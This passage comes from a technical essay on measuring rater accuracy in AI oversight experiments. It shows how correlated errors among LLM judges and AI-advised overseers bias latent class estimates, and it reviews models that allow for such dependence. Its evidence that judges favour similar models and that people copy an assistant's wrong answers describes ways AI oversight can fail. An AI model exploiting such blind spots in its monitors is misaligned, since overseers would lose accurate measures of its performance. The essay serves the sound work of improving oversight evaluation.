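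Knowing each judge's error rates would not by itself fix the problem. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) constructs a case in which every judge is better than chance and the researcher knows their error rates exactly. The judges sometimes favour the wrong answer together, and a method that assumes independence treats their agreement as overwhelming evidence. Its share of wrong labels stays above a fixed level however many judges vote. In the same case, a method that accounts for the correlations between votes makes almost no mistakes with a large panel, because the judges are far more likely to vote together on one of the two kinds of item. The case is deliberately extreme, but it separates the harm of assuming independence from the harm of using poor judges.

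A consensus can still be a good substitute for an answer key when it is nearly always right. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested how well four models read the direction of symbols on eye charts. Across eight combinations of model and operating mode, accuracy had a correlation of 0.998 with the rate of agreement with the majority answer. GPT in its fast mode agreed with the majority answer on 97.2% of symbols and was right on 97.0%. The figures were 44.2% and 43.0% for Gemini, and 67.7% and 64.1% for Grok.

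The consensus ranked these models well because it was right on most charts and because their accuracies were far apart. A correlation also doesn't show whether all the scores are too high, and agreement with the consensus exceeded accuracy in all three of these examples. The study warns about a chart on which every symbol pointed right. The models shared a tendency to answer "right", so agreement with the consensus would have matched accuracy there even if the models had not read the symbols. Ranking an expert and an overseer whose accuracies differ by ten points would be harder, especially on questions chosen because models often get them wrong.

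### Why estimated error rates tend to be too low

A result published by Uebersax in 1988, which Spencer later extended, explains why latent class models so often make raters look better than they are. The model sorts items into two hidden classes, and researchers interpret them as the true answers. In practice the hidden classes may match the truth only imperfectly. Uebersax proved that the model then understates a rater's false alarms and misses, or at best gets them right, under two conditions:

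- measured against the hidden classes, the rater's false-alarm and miss rates add up to no more than 1;
- once an item's hidden class is fixed, its true answer says nothing more about how the rater will answer.

The proof splits the truly negative items by hidden class. In the hidden negative class, the rater says yes at the estimated false-alarm rate. In the hidden positive class, the rater says yes at 1 minus the estimated miss rate, which is at least as high by the first condition. The true false-alarm rate is an average of these two rates, so it cannot be lower than the estimated one. The argument for misses is the same.

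The judges in the running example satisfy both conditions if they are noisy copies of a hidden consensus. Each judge differs from the consensus on 8.5% of items, and the consensus is right on 92%. A judge is therefore wrong on 8.5% of the items where the consensus is right and on 91.5% of those where it is wrong. The judge's true error rate is the weighted average, 15%, but the model estimates it as 8.5%.

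The expert does not satisfy the second condition. When the consensus is wrong, the expert is still right 90% of the time, so the true answer strongly predicts the expert's choice. The model counts each of these correct answers as an error, which raises the expert's estimated error rate from 10% to 16%. Uebersax's result therefore applies to the raters whose shared habits define the hidden classes, but the bias is in the opposite direction for an independent expert in the minority.

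Spencer illustrates the result with the three hearing tests from *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, for which a reference measure supplied the truth:

| Test | False positives, estimated | False positives, measured | Misses, estimated | Misses, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9% | 40.1% | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 36.0% | 23.8% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 31.2% | 53.7% | 10.2% | 24.9% |

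All six estimates are too low, and the first is less than a third of the measured rate. No test here is equivalent to the independent expert. The most likely reason for the low estimates is that all three tests tend to fail on the same people, so each makes the other two look better. Torrance found the same pattern in simulations where every pair of raters had correlated errors.

In Spencer's other example, researchers asked 954 University of Maryland graduates about poor grades in three differently worded questions and checked the answers against university records. The latent class model estimated that the first question missed 2.1% of the graduates who had received a D or an F, and that the third missed 1.2%. The actual rates were 26.2% and 25.0%. Each graduate answered all three questions, so someone who had forgotten a bad grade, or preferred not to mention it, would probably give the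 same false answer each time.

The estimated false-positive rates in that survey were close to the real ones, though one was slightly too high (3.2% instead of 2.9%), which Spencer says could be chance. The guarantee also weakens when error rates vary with a known feature of the items. For the 271 criminal trials, where error rates varied with the strength of the evidence, Spencer's extension gives only a lower bound. Under that bound, the judges' true rate of convicting innocent defendants could be about 18 points below the model's estimate of 37%, even before sampling error.

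There is direct evidence of the bias in language models. Gorbett and colleagues used Dawid and Skene's method to estimate how often each of their models accepts false claims. Two models cannot both accept a false claim more often than either accepts one alone, so their shared error rate should not exceed the smaller of their two estimates. For claims about the sentiment of film reviews, it did for 51 of 78 pairs, which means the smaller estimate was too low. The same happened for 39 of 105 pairs on a test of whether one text implies another, 33 of 91 on questions about a passage, and only 9 of 105 on short factual statements. This check catches only large underestimates, because an estimate can be too low and still exceed the pair's shared error rate.

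### When the bias is small

*Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* reached a much more reassuring conclusion than Torrance.

That 2017 study examined how much dependence a realistic cause could produce. It simulated data in which an unrecorded feature of patients, such as disease severity, changes the sensitivity of two tests, and then fitted a latent class model that ignored the feature. The bias was generally small even when the feature had a moderate effect. Where there was bias, a model with an added term for the tests' covariance worked well.

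The mathematics behind this also applies to model judges. Suppose a share h of the questions is hard, and that two judges' accuracies are lower on those questions by d₁ and d₂. If nothing else links their errors, the covariance between them is

h × (1 − h) × d₁ × d₂.

Because the two drops are multiplied together, moderate drops produce very little covariance. If both judges are right on 95% of one half of the questions and 75% of the other, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.01, and phi is only 0.08. The three-rater formula would then give accuracy estimates of 88.5% for the expert and 86% for each judge, both less than two points from the truth.

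A phi of 0.39 requires something much stronger. It would arise, for example, if each judge were right 95% of the time on 83% of the questions but only 35% of the time on the other 17%. On two-option questions, 35% is worse than guessing, so those questions would have to mislead the judges, not just be somewhat harder for them. The reassuring result therefore applies when raters all find some items a bit harder, while Torrance's applies when they share specific misconceptions. The correlations measured between language models are closer to the second case.

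The bias also depends on which kind of error the raters share. The hidden feature in the 2017 simulations changed the tests' sensitivities, so the tests missed the same patients. Torrance also found only mild bias when two raters shared misses but not false alarms, because at low prevalence there are few positives to miss. Shared false alarms caused the severe bias, which appeared at a phi as low as 0.10 when positives were rare. A small correlation is therefore reassuring when positives and negatives are about equally common, but not in a search for rare flaws.

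Correlation between the judges also distorts the estimates less when the judges are more accurate, because they have fewer mistakes to share. With two judges who are each right 95% of the time and a phi of 0.39, the three-rater formula gives an estimated accuracy of 88% for the expert and 97% for each judge. With two judges who are each right 70% of the time and the same phi, it gives 73% for the expert and 85% for each judge.

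## When the model judge shares errors with the overseer's AI assistant

Even a single model judge can share errors with the overseer, because in many oversight experiments a language model also advises the overseer. If the overseer accepts a wrong answer from this assistant and the judge gives the same answer, the latent class model treats their agreement as evidence that both are right and the expert is wrong.

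### One judge and an advised overseer

Take again an expert who is 90% accurate, an overseer who is 80% accurate and a judge that is 85% accurate. If their errors were independent, the overseer and the judge would both be wrong on 30 of 1,000 two-option questions. Suppose they are both wrong on 60, which is a phi of 0.21, while the expert's errors remain independent of theirs. For the overseer and the judge, c (agreement minus disagreement) is then

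0.42 + 0.21 × √(0.64 × 0.51) = 0.54.

They agree on 77% of questions instead of 71%. The other two pairs agree as often as before, so the three-rater formula gives:

| Rater | r² | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.48 × 0.56 / 0.54 = 0.498 | 85.3% | 90% |
| Overseer | 0.48 × 0.54 / 0.56 = 0.463 | 84.0% | 80% |
| Model judge | 0.56 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.630 | 89.7% | 85% |

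The ten-point gap between expert and overseer shrinks to about one point. At a phi above about 0.25, the overseer would appear more accurate than the expert.

This error makes the oversight method under test look better than it is. Scoring the overseer against the expert's answers gives an accuracy of 74%, which is six points too low. Adding the judge gives 84%, which is four points too high, and researchers could conclude that the assistant had brought non-experts almost to expert level. As usual with three raters, the statistical model's fit would not reveal the error.

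### How often people adopt an assistant's mistakes

An overseer and an assistant may both get a question wrong just because it is hard, so to isolate the effect of the assistant's advice, researchers have to control whether the advice is right. Shaw and Nave did this in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, which reports three experiments with 1,372 participants. Participants answered questions from an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. They could choose whether to consult a chatbot, and hidden instructions determined whether it answered correctly.

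PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that participants in the first experiment were right about 46% of the time without a chatbot, 71% when it gave the right answer and 31% when it gave a wrong one. Those who opened the chat followed about 80% of its wrong answers and over 90% of its right ones. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports that access to the chatbot made participants more confident even though roughly half its answers were wrong. Asking overseers how sure they are would therefore be a poor way to find the mistakes they copied from an AI assistant.

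People can learn to distrust a bad assistant if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five two-option questions with a language model. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted a consistently helpful model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the consistently wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the helpful one. Overseers usually lack such feedback because they cannot check the answers.

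More information about the advice doesn't necessarily help people judge it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode only 35% to 44% of the wrong advice from a system that was right 75% of the time. Richer interfaces led them to follow more of its advice, both right and wrong. The kind of information may matter more than the amount. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that fact-checkers relied too heavily on an assistant when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence.

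Wrong AI suggestions mislead experts too, though less often than novices. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' agreement with a language model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. An oversight experiment should therefore also collect the expert's answers without AI assistance, because an assisted expert may repeat the AI's mistakes.

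*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that when question-answering teams' initial answer was right, AI advice misled them only 1.7% of the time. Having their own answer first may have protected them, but the rate rose above 10% when several AIs agreed on a wrong answer.

### Correlation without new mistakes

An assistant can make the overseer's errors more like its own without adding any. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared three groups on 122 questions about which the model GPT-5-mini was least confident. One group worked alone. Another saw the model's two likeliest answers with brief explanations. A third answered parts of each question, and the model assembled a final answer. Their accuracy figures also determine phi between a participant's errors and the model's:

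| Group | Accuracy where the model was right | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Phi with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 43.5% | 19.3% | 0.26 |
| Saw two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 0.36 |
| Answered parts | 35.8% | 20.5% | 0.17 |

When the model was wrong, participants who saw its answers adopted them 61% of the time. They were still no less accurate on those questions than people working alone, many of whom made some other mistake. Phi rose because assistance removed mistakes mainly on questions the model got right, so a larger share of the remaining mistakes were on questions it got wrong. The third group's lower phi could be due to chance, because its accuracy didn't differ significantly from the unassisted group's.

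The judge need not be the same model as the assistant. If the overseer's and judge's errors are related only through the assistant's, then

phi (overseer, judge) = phi (overseer, assistant) × phi (assistant, judge).

Multiplying the 0.36 from this experiment by 0.39, the average in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gives 0.14. The formula would then estimate the expert's accuracy at 87% and the overseer's at 83%, a gap of four points instead of ten. To reach the example's 0.21, the first correlation would have to be about 0.54 instead of 0.36. But questions that are hard for everyone also add to the correlation, and even the unassisted participants had a phi of 0.26 with the model. That 0.26 may be unusually high because the questions came from sources of very different difficulty.

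*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) provides the closest real analogue of the overseer and judge. Crowd workers labelled the themes in excerpts from conversations about COVID-19, either alone or with suggestions from GPT-4. The unassisted majority chose 40% of GPT-4's suggested labels, while the assisted majorities chose 81% to 87%. GPT-4's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones.

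Llama, a model from another developer, scored 0.44 against the unassisted labels but 0.62 against GPT-4's labels. GPT-4's suggestions therefore moved people towards labels that a second model also tended to choose. These labels are partly a matter of opinion, so the shift shows that the suggestions influenced people, but not necessarily that they caused errors. Schroeder and colleagues did not score Llama against the GPT-4-assisted labels.

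### Measuring how similar two models are

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that could help researchers compare a possible judge with the assistant. They call it Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Language models assign a probability to each answer option. Observed agreement is how often two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities. This captures similarities that comparing only final answers would miss. For example, if one model gives two options 51% and 49% and the other gives them 49% and 51%, their final answers differ although their probabilities are almost identical.

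Chance agreement is what two independent models of the same ability would reach. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of p₁ and p₂, and every question has n options,

chance agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (n − 1).

For two models that average 0.7 on four-option questions, the agreement expected if they were independent is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. If their observed agreement is 0.64, CAPA is 0.12 / 0.48 = 0.25. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and values near 1 mean they are nearly identical. The formula spreads wrong answers evenly over the wrong options, so CAPA is higher when some wrong options are more tempting than others.

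On two-option questions, CAPA calculated from final answers equals phi when both raters are equally accurate, and is otherwise slightly closer to zero. For the overseer and judge in the example, CAPA is (0.77 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.21.

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether judges favour models like themselves. They had 39 models answer 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions, once with the multiple-choice options and once without. They used the multiple-choice answers to calculate each model's accuracy and its CAPA with each judge. Nine judges then marked the open-ended answers right or wrong without seeing the answer key.

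The share of a model's answers that a judge accepted had an average correlation of 0.84 with the CAPA similarity between the model and the judge. Some of this correlation is legitimate, since more accurate models deserve higher marks and also tend to resemble capable judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 and statistically significant for all nine judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Qwen2.5-7B had a multiple-choice accuracy of 41% and Llama-3.1-70B had 51%.

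The control is imperfect because it uses multiple-choice accuracy, while the judges marked open-ended answers. The Qwen2.5 models did unusually well on open-ended questions, which could explain part of that example. But when checked against the answer key, the judges generally accepted too many wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B was good at spotting weak models' mistakes but missed more mistakes by stronger models, which were also more similar to it.

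In a separate analysis of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that errors become more alike as models improve. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA with models in its group from other developers. CAPA rose with accuracy on MMLU-Pro, including in each of its 14 subjects, and on most tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems. Wrong answer keys could contribute to this, but probably not much, since even Llama-3.1-70B was right only about half the time.

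Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend either, because CAPA was only slightly higher on the hardest questions. The trend was steeper among models trained to follow instructions, possibly because developers use similar data for that training. Goel and colleagues doubt that changing a model's internal design would be enough to make its errors differ from other models' errors, though their own small comparison suggests it might help. Falcon Mamba, which doesn't use the standard transformer design, had a CAPA of about 0.06 with instruction-trained models from Meta and Mistral, while a transformer from the same developer as Falcon Mamba had about 0.17.

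These results are correlational. Nobody has tested whether reducing a model's similarity to a judge, while keeping its ability constant, lowers the scores the judge gives it.

### A judge from another developer

An obvious precaution is to choose a judge from a different company than the assistant's, which also rules out using the assistant itself. In Chen's data, repeated answers from one model had a correlation of 0.80, whereas pairs of models from the same family had a phi at most 0.07 higher than pairs from different families. The table shows how such differences would affect the example if the overseer's errors have a phi of 0.54 with the assistant's.

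| Phi between assistant and judge | Phi between overseer and judge | Estimate for the expert (truth: 90%) | Estimate for the overseer (truth: 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (the same model) | 0.43 | 82% | 88% |
| 0.39 | 0.21 | 85% | 84% |
| 0.32 | 0.17 | 86% | 83% |
| 0 | 0 | 90% | 80% |

Using a model other than the assistant as the judge makes a large difference. Choosing a judge from a different developer as well widens the gap between expert and overseer only from about one point to about three.

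### Keeping the assistant's arguments from the judge

A model judge should answer each question itself, without seeing the overseer's conversation, especially when the overseer has an AI assistant. A judge that read the conversation could accept the same misleading argument as the overseer. In experiments by Jones, Wong and colleagues, conversations persuaded people much more effectively than a bare statement of the assistant's answer, though the experiments didn't test models. Goel and colleagues' results suggest that a judge that graded the overseer's answer would probably favour answers copied from an assistant similar to itself.

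These precautions don't remove the errors that both models would make even if they worked separately. Goel and colleagues' work and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* both measured correlations between models that answered without seeing each other's arguments. Blinding the judge keeps the correlation from rising above that level but cannot lower it.

### An unassisted control group

Researchers can also have a second group of overseers answer the same questions without the assistant, and compare both groups with the same expert and judge. The second group has no assistant to copy, so its errors should be less correlated with the judge's. Xu et al. and Schroeder et al. both included unassisted groups, though neither fitted a latent class model.

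Suppose unassisted overseers are 70% accurate and assisted ones 80%, so the true gain is ten points.

| Method | Unassisted | Assisted | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
| Expert's answers as the key | 66% | 74% | 8 points |
| Three-rater formula, phi of 0.21 only in the assisted group | 70% | 84% | 14 points |
| Three-rater formula, phi of 0.21 in both groups | 74% | 84% | 10 points |

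If the judge's errors are equally correlated with both groups' errors, the biases nearly cancel and the estimated gain is about right. If they are correlated only with the assisted group's errors, the estimated gain is too large, and using the expert's answers as the answer key would be more accurate.

The control group can help researchers detect the problem. Both analyses use the same expert and the same questions, so they should give the same estimate of the expert's accuracy. In the third row of the table, the estimate is 90% with the unassisted group and 85% with the assisted one. A difference too large to be chance means that errors are correlated in at least one group, but with only 200 questions, a five-point difference could easily be chance.

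Researchers could then estimate the expert's accuracy from the unassisted group and use it to correct the assisted group's score. The expert's r, defined as 2 × accuracy − 1, is 0.8. The assisted overseers' c with the expert is 0.48, and dividing it by 0.8 gives an r of 0.6, which corresponds to their true accuracy of 80%. The judge affects this calculation only through the estimate of the expert's accuracy.

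The correction works only if the unassisted group's errors are nearly independent of the judge's. If hard questions cause even a small correlation between their errors (phi = 0.10), the estimate of the expert's accuracy falls to 86% and the corrected estimate for assisted overseers rises to 83%. At 0.26, the correlation between the errors of Xu and colleagues' unassisted participants and those of GPT-5-mini, the corrected estimate is 88%, which is worse than the uncorrected 84%. Shared errors especially distort the estimates for less accurate overseers, who agree with the judge only slightly more often than chance, so a few shared mistakes change their estimates considerably.

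## Models that allow for dependence between raters

Researchers can drop the assumption of independence by adding terms for shared mistakes to the latent class model. Zhang and Martinez needed only one extra unknown to do this for repeated answers from a single model. An oversight experiment needs terms for mistakes that different raters share, and each term adds another unknown to estimate from the data.

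### Covariance terms

Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, add a covariance for each pair of raters who may err together, using formulas from a 1985 paper by Vacek. For truly positive items,

P(both say yes) = Se₁ × Se₂ + cov,

P(only rater 1 says yes) = Se₁ × (1 − Se₂) − cov.

For positive items, the model adds a covariance, cov, to the probability that both raters say yes and to the probability that both say no, which leaves each rater's sensitivity unchanged. A second covariance does the same for negative items. For two judges that are each 85% accurate with a phi of 0.39, the covariance is 0.05, so they are both right on 77% of items instead of the 72% expected if they were independent. The largest possible covariance is the smaller of the two sensitivities minus their product. In this example it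 is 0.1275, and at that value the two judges would always give the same answer.

Two covariances per pair soon outnumber the data:

| Yes/no raters | Free numbers in the data | Unknowns, all independent | Unknowns, one dependent pair | Unknowns, every pair dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 13 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 11 | 21 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 | 13 | 31 |
| 6 | 63 | 13 | 15 | 43 |

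With an expert, an overseer and two model judges, the full version has six more unknowns than the data can determine. Dendukuri and Joseph make up for such shortfalls with priors. As a rule of thumb, they say researchers need informative priors on at least as many unknowns as the data leave undetermined, which is four when there are two raters.

Dendukuri and Joseph applied the method to 162 Cambodian refugees in Canada, whom doctors had tested for the parasitic worm *Strongyloides*. A stool examination was positive for 25% of them and a blood test for 77%. Experts in tropical medicine supplied plausible ranges for the accuracy of both tests. Nobody knew how strongly the tests' errors were related, so Dendukuri and Joseph treated every feasible covariance as equally likely. Allowing for dependence in this way raised the estimated prevalence from 76% to 85% and widened the 95% interval from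 52–91% to 54–99%. When they set both covariances to their maximum, the estimate was 91%.

The experts' opinions mattered just as much. They disagreed most about how often the blood test was right for uninfected people. The lower end of the interval for prevalence was 76% with an optimistic prior for that figure and 53% with a pessimistic one. Testing more refugees would not have settled the disagreement, because two tests are not enough to identify the unknowns.

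Covariances are also awkward to fit for more than two raters. They must stay within a range that gives every combination of answers a probability between 0 and 1. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) notes that simple formulas for this range rarely exist beyond two tests. Software can discard impossible values during fitting, but the priors may then differ from the ones the researcher chose.

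### A shared random effect

Qu, Tan and Kutner proposed a different model in 1996, which Dendukuri and Joseph adapted. It attributes shared mistakes to a hidden feature of each item, such as how severe a patient's illness is or how visible a flaw in a program is. Each item has a score z, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and every rater faces the same score:

P(rater j says yes) = Φ(aⱼ + bⱼ × z).

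Here Φ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, aⱼ sets how readily the rater answers yes, and bⱼ sets how much the rater's answers depend on the hidden feature. Each rater has one pair of values for positive items and another for negative ones. Averaging over the positive items gives a sensitivity of Φ(aⱼ / √(1 + bⱼ²)), so the model estimates rater accuracy.

For example, a judge with a = 1.75 and b = 1.36 for flawed programs catches 96% of flaws of average visibility, 65% of flaws one standard deviation harder to see, and 17% of flaws two standard deviations harder to see. Its overall sensitivity is 85%, and two such judges have a phi of about 0.39 on flawed programs.

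With separate values of a and b for each of four raters, the model has 17 unknowns, two more than the data can determine. Researchers often give every rater the same b within each class, which reduces the number to 11. In an oversight experiment, this would mean assuming that the expert and the overseer share mistakes as strongly as the two judges do. Setting b to zero for the expert and the overseer avoids this, but the researcher must already know that only the judges' errors are related.

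A single hidden feature also limits which patterns of dependence the model can represent. If the two judges share one set of misconceptions and the two people share another, b must be above zero for all four raters. The model then implies that the people also share mistakes with the judges. Okkaoglu and colleagues point out that representing two separate pairs requires a second random effect, which makes the model more complex and slower to fit.

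*Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this restriction matters by simulating five tests and comparing the shared-effect model with one that gives every pair its own correlation. The shared-effect model did acceptably on data simulated from it. When the correlations among positives ranged from 0.10 to 0.65 across pairs, it failed, and it sometimes did worse than a model that assumes independence. The correlations in a panel of two people and several language models probably vary at least as much.

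The more flexible model did best overall in those simulations. However, it has as many unknowns as the covariance model in which every pair is dependent, and Cerullo and colleagues gave it moderately informative priors for the most trusted test.

### Ising models for panels of language models

Balasubramanian and colleagues adapted the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets, for panels of language models. Code each judge's answer J as 1 for yes and 0 for no. For items with a given true answer, the probability of a pattern of answers is proportional to

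exp(Σ hⱼJⱼ + Σ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ),

where the second sum runs over pairs of judges. The value hⱼ reflects how readily judge j says yes, and Wⱼₖ reflects how much more often judges j and k say yes together than their separate tendencies would produce. For the two judges with a phi of 0.39, W is about 2.2 on positive items, so a yes from one judge multiplies the odds of a yes from the other by about nine.

Medical statisticians call this a log-linear model. Any values of h and W produce valid probabilities, which is not true of covariances. A judge's sensitivity is no longer a single parameter, but it is easy to calculate by adding up the probabilities, for a positive item, of all the rating patterns that include a yes from that judge.

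If W is the same for positive and negative items, the model has 15 unknowns for 15 free numbers with four raters, and the best rule for combining the answers is still a weighted vote, as under independence. If W differs between positive and negative items, the model has as many unknowns as the covariance model, and the best rule also takes into account which judges agree with each other.

Balasubramanian and colleagues fitted both versions to the answers of six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, without using labels. The table shows how often the combined answer matched the human label.

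| Task | Ising, W differs | Ising, W the same | Weighted vote assuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer the question? | 90% | 88% | 82% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 79% | 77% | 72% |
| Is a summary correct? | 68% | 64% | 61% |

The gains of seven or eight points in labelling are large, but the study does not compare the six judges' fitted error rates with their actual ones, which is the comparison that matters for an oversight experiment. Balasubramanian and colleagues also tuned some settings by hand for the best performance. If they used the human labels for this, researchers without an answer key could not expect the same gains.

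Their theoretical example is more extreme. Three judges vote on one item, and a method that is given each judge's exact error rates but assumes independence puts the probability of "yes" at 97%, when the correct probability is 4%. However, two of the three judges are wrong far more often than right, and few researchers would accept such judges in a panel.

The correlations between pairs of judges do not determine how often three judges fail together, as Chen's work on panels showed, so a model with pairwise terms must also assume that frequency. An Ising model sets it with one formula and a random-effect model with another. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that the two models nearly coincide when the dependence is weak. They can diverge when it is strong, and correlations between language models are often strong.

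### CARE

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) presents another method for panels of language models. The method first appeared in 2025 in *From Many Voices to One*. It assumes that judges respond both to an answer's true quality and to confounders, which are hidden features, such as length or style, that make judges agree for reasons unrelated to quality.

The method inverts the covariance matrix of the judges' scores and splits the inverse into a part with few non-zero entries, which represents direct links between particular judges, and a part built from a few hidden factors. One version, CARE-SVD, takes the strongest factor as quality and weights the judges by how closely their scores follow it. This produces a better score for each item but does not estimate any judge's sensitivity or specificity.

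The other version, CARE-Tensor, comes closer to what an oversight experiment needs. It sorts the judges into three groups whose errors are independent once quality and the confounder are both fixed. With two levels of quality q and two of the confounder c, there are four kinds of item. For judges i, j and k from different groups, the share of items on which all three say yes is

Σ π(q,c) × μᵢ(q,c) × μⱼ(q,c) × μₖ(q,c),

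where π is the share of items of each kind and μ is the probability that a judge says yes to that kind. This extends the three-rater model from two hidden classes to four. Averaging a judge's μ over the high-quality items gives its sensitivity, so CARE-Tensor can estimate rater accuracy, although Zhao and colleagues report only how accurate the combined answers are.

CARE was tested on 12 datasets with panels of 11 to 20 small models. CARE-SVD had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical scores. The headline result is a 26.8% reduction in error on one of these six, compared with majority voting. On the same dataset, the reduction is about 9% compared with averaging the scores, which is the more natural choice for numbers.

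On the other six datasets, where judges classified texts or chose between two responses, results varied more. On one set of choices between responses, Dawid and Skene's method was right 55% of the time, majority voting 70% and CARE-Tensor 78%. But modelling dependence in the wrong way can be worse than ignoring it. On another such set, CARE-SVD was right 54% of the time, compared with 63% for majority voting and 70% for CARE-Tensor.

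Zhao and colleagues also tested empty answers, such as the words "Thought process:", which many judges mistakenly accept as correct. Majority voting accepted that answer 67% of the time, and CARE-Tensor never did. For the phrase "step by step", CARE-Tensor reduced the false acceptance rate only from 57% to 39%.

CARE's weak point is that, by default, it identifies quality as the factor that causes the strongest shared variation among the judges. If a shared misconception has a stronger influence than quality, CARE will label the misconception as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings where this is a concern.

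CARE-Tensor also needs a larger panel than most oversight experiments could include. With four kinds of item, Kruskal's condition requires the three groups' ranks to add up to at least 10. An expert and an overseer who each answer yes or no contribute at most 2 each, and a single group of model judges contributes at most 4, however many judges it contains, so the total is at most 8.

### Two people and two dependent judges

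A much simpler solution exists if the two model judges share mistakes only with each other. Let E be the expert, O the overseer, and 1 and 2 the judges. As before, r measures a rater's accuracy and c a pair's agreement. The expert's accuracy then follows from either judge:

r_E² = c_EO × c_E1 / c_O1 = c_EO × c_E2 / c_O2.

Neither expression contains c₁₂, the only number that the judges' shared mistakes affect. With judges that are 85% accurate and have a phi of 0.39, both give 0.48 × 0.56 / 0.42 = 0.64, which is the correct 90% for the expert. The four-rater fit that assumed independence gave 86%. Once the accuracies are known, c₁₂ reveals how strongly the judges' errors are related:

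phi = (0.69 − 0.7²) / (1 − 0.7²) = 0.39.

The solution also works with separate sensitivities and specificities. The researcher can treat the two judges as one rater with four answers: yes–yes, yes–no, no–yes and no–no. That leaves three independent raters, which is just enough to meet Kruskal's condition. The model then has 11 unknowns, and the data provide 15 free numbers to estimate them.

One judge would have been enough to identify the expert's accuracy. The second judge makes it possible to test the assumptions, because if they hold,

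c_E1 × c_O2 = c_E2 × c_O1.

Both sides equal r_E × r_O × r₁ × r₂, so the equation holds even if the judges differ in accuracy. Suppose judge 1 also shares mistakes with the overseer, with a phi of 0.21, and judge 2 does not. Then c_O1 rises from 0.42 to 0.54, and the two sides become 0.24 and 0.30. With 200 questions, that gap is about two standard errors, so a conventional significance test would miss it about half the time.

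More questions would solve that problem, but the check would still pass if both judges shared mistakes with the overseer to the same degree. In that case, c_O1 and c_O2 are both 0.54, and both sides of the check are 0.30. Either judge then gives the same biased estimates as in the earlier one-judge example, 85% for the expert and 84% for the overseer. In general, the check passes whenever the shared mistakes raise c_O1 and c_O2 in the same proportion. This is quite likely when the overseer has an AI assistant, because two judges from different developers may resemble the assistant to a similar degree.

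The check also cannot detect mistakes that the expert and the overseer share, because c_EO does not appear in it. If a shared misconception gives their errors a phi of 0.2, c_EO rises from 0.48 to 0.58. The check still passes, but the estimated accuracies rise to 94% for the expert and 83% for the overseer.

Adding covariances for both pairs, the two people and the two judges, does not help. The model would then have 13 unknowns, fewer than the 15 free numbers in the data, but the answer-pattern probabilities it can produce vary in only 11 dimensions. Infinitely many solutions therefore fit equally well, as in Goodman's counterexample.

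### Which raters share mistakes?

The solution for two people and two judges depends on knowing that the judges are the dependent pair. The answers themselves cannot show this. In the running example, a model in which only the people share mistakes produces exactly the same frequency for each of the 16 possible patterns of answers:

| | Only the judges share mistakes | Only the people share mistakes |
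|---|---|---|
| Expert's accuracy | 90% | 84% |
| Overseer's accuracy | 80% | 75% |
| Each judge's accuracy | 85% | 91.5% |
| Phi between the judges | 0.39 | 0 |
| Phi between the people | 0 | 0.22 |

In the second column, the model treats the judges' consensus as the truth. When the consensus is wrong, the expert and the overseer are often both right, and the model treats this as a shared mistake. Under independence, the high rate of agreement between the expert and the overseer was evidence against the consensus. When the model allows a covariance between them, the covariance accounts for their agreement, which then no longer counts against the consensus.

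*A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, by Albert and Dodd (2004), shows that estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence can be biased if a model assumes the wrong form of dependence between tests, and that with few tests the model's fit may not reveal the mistake.

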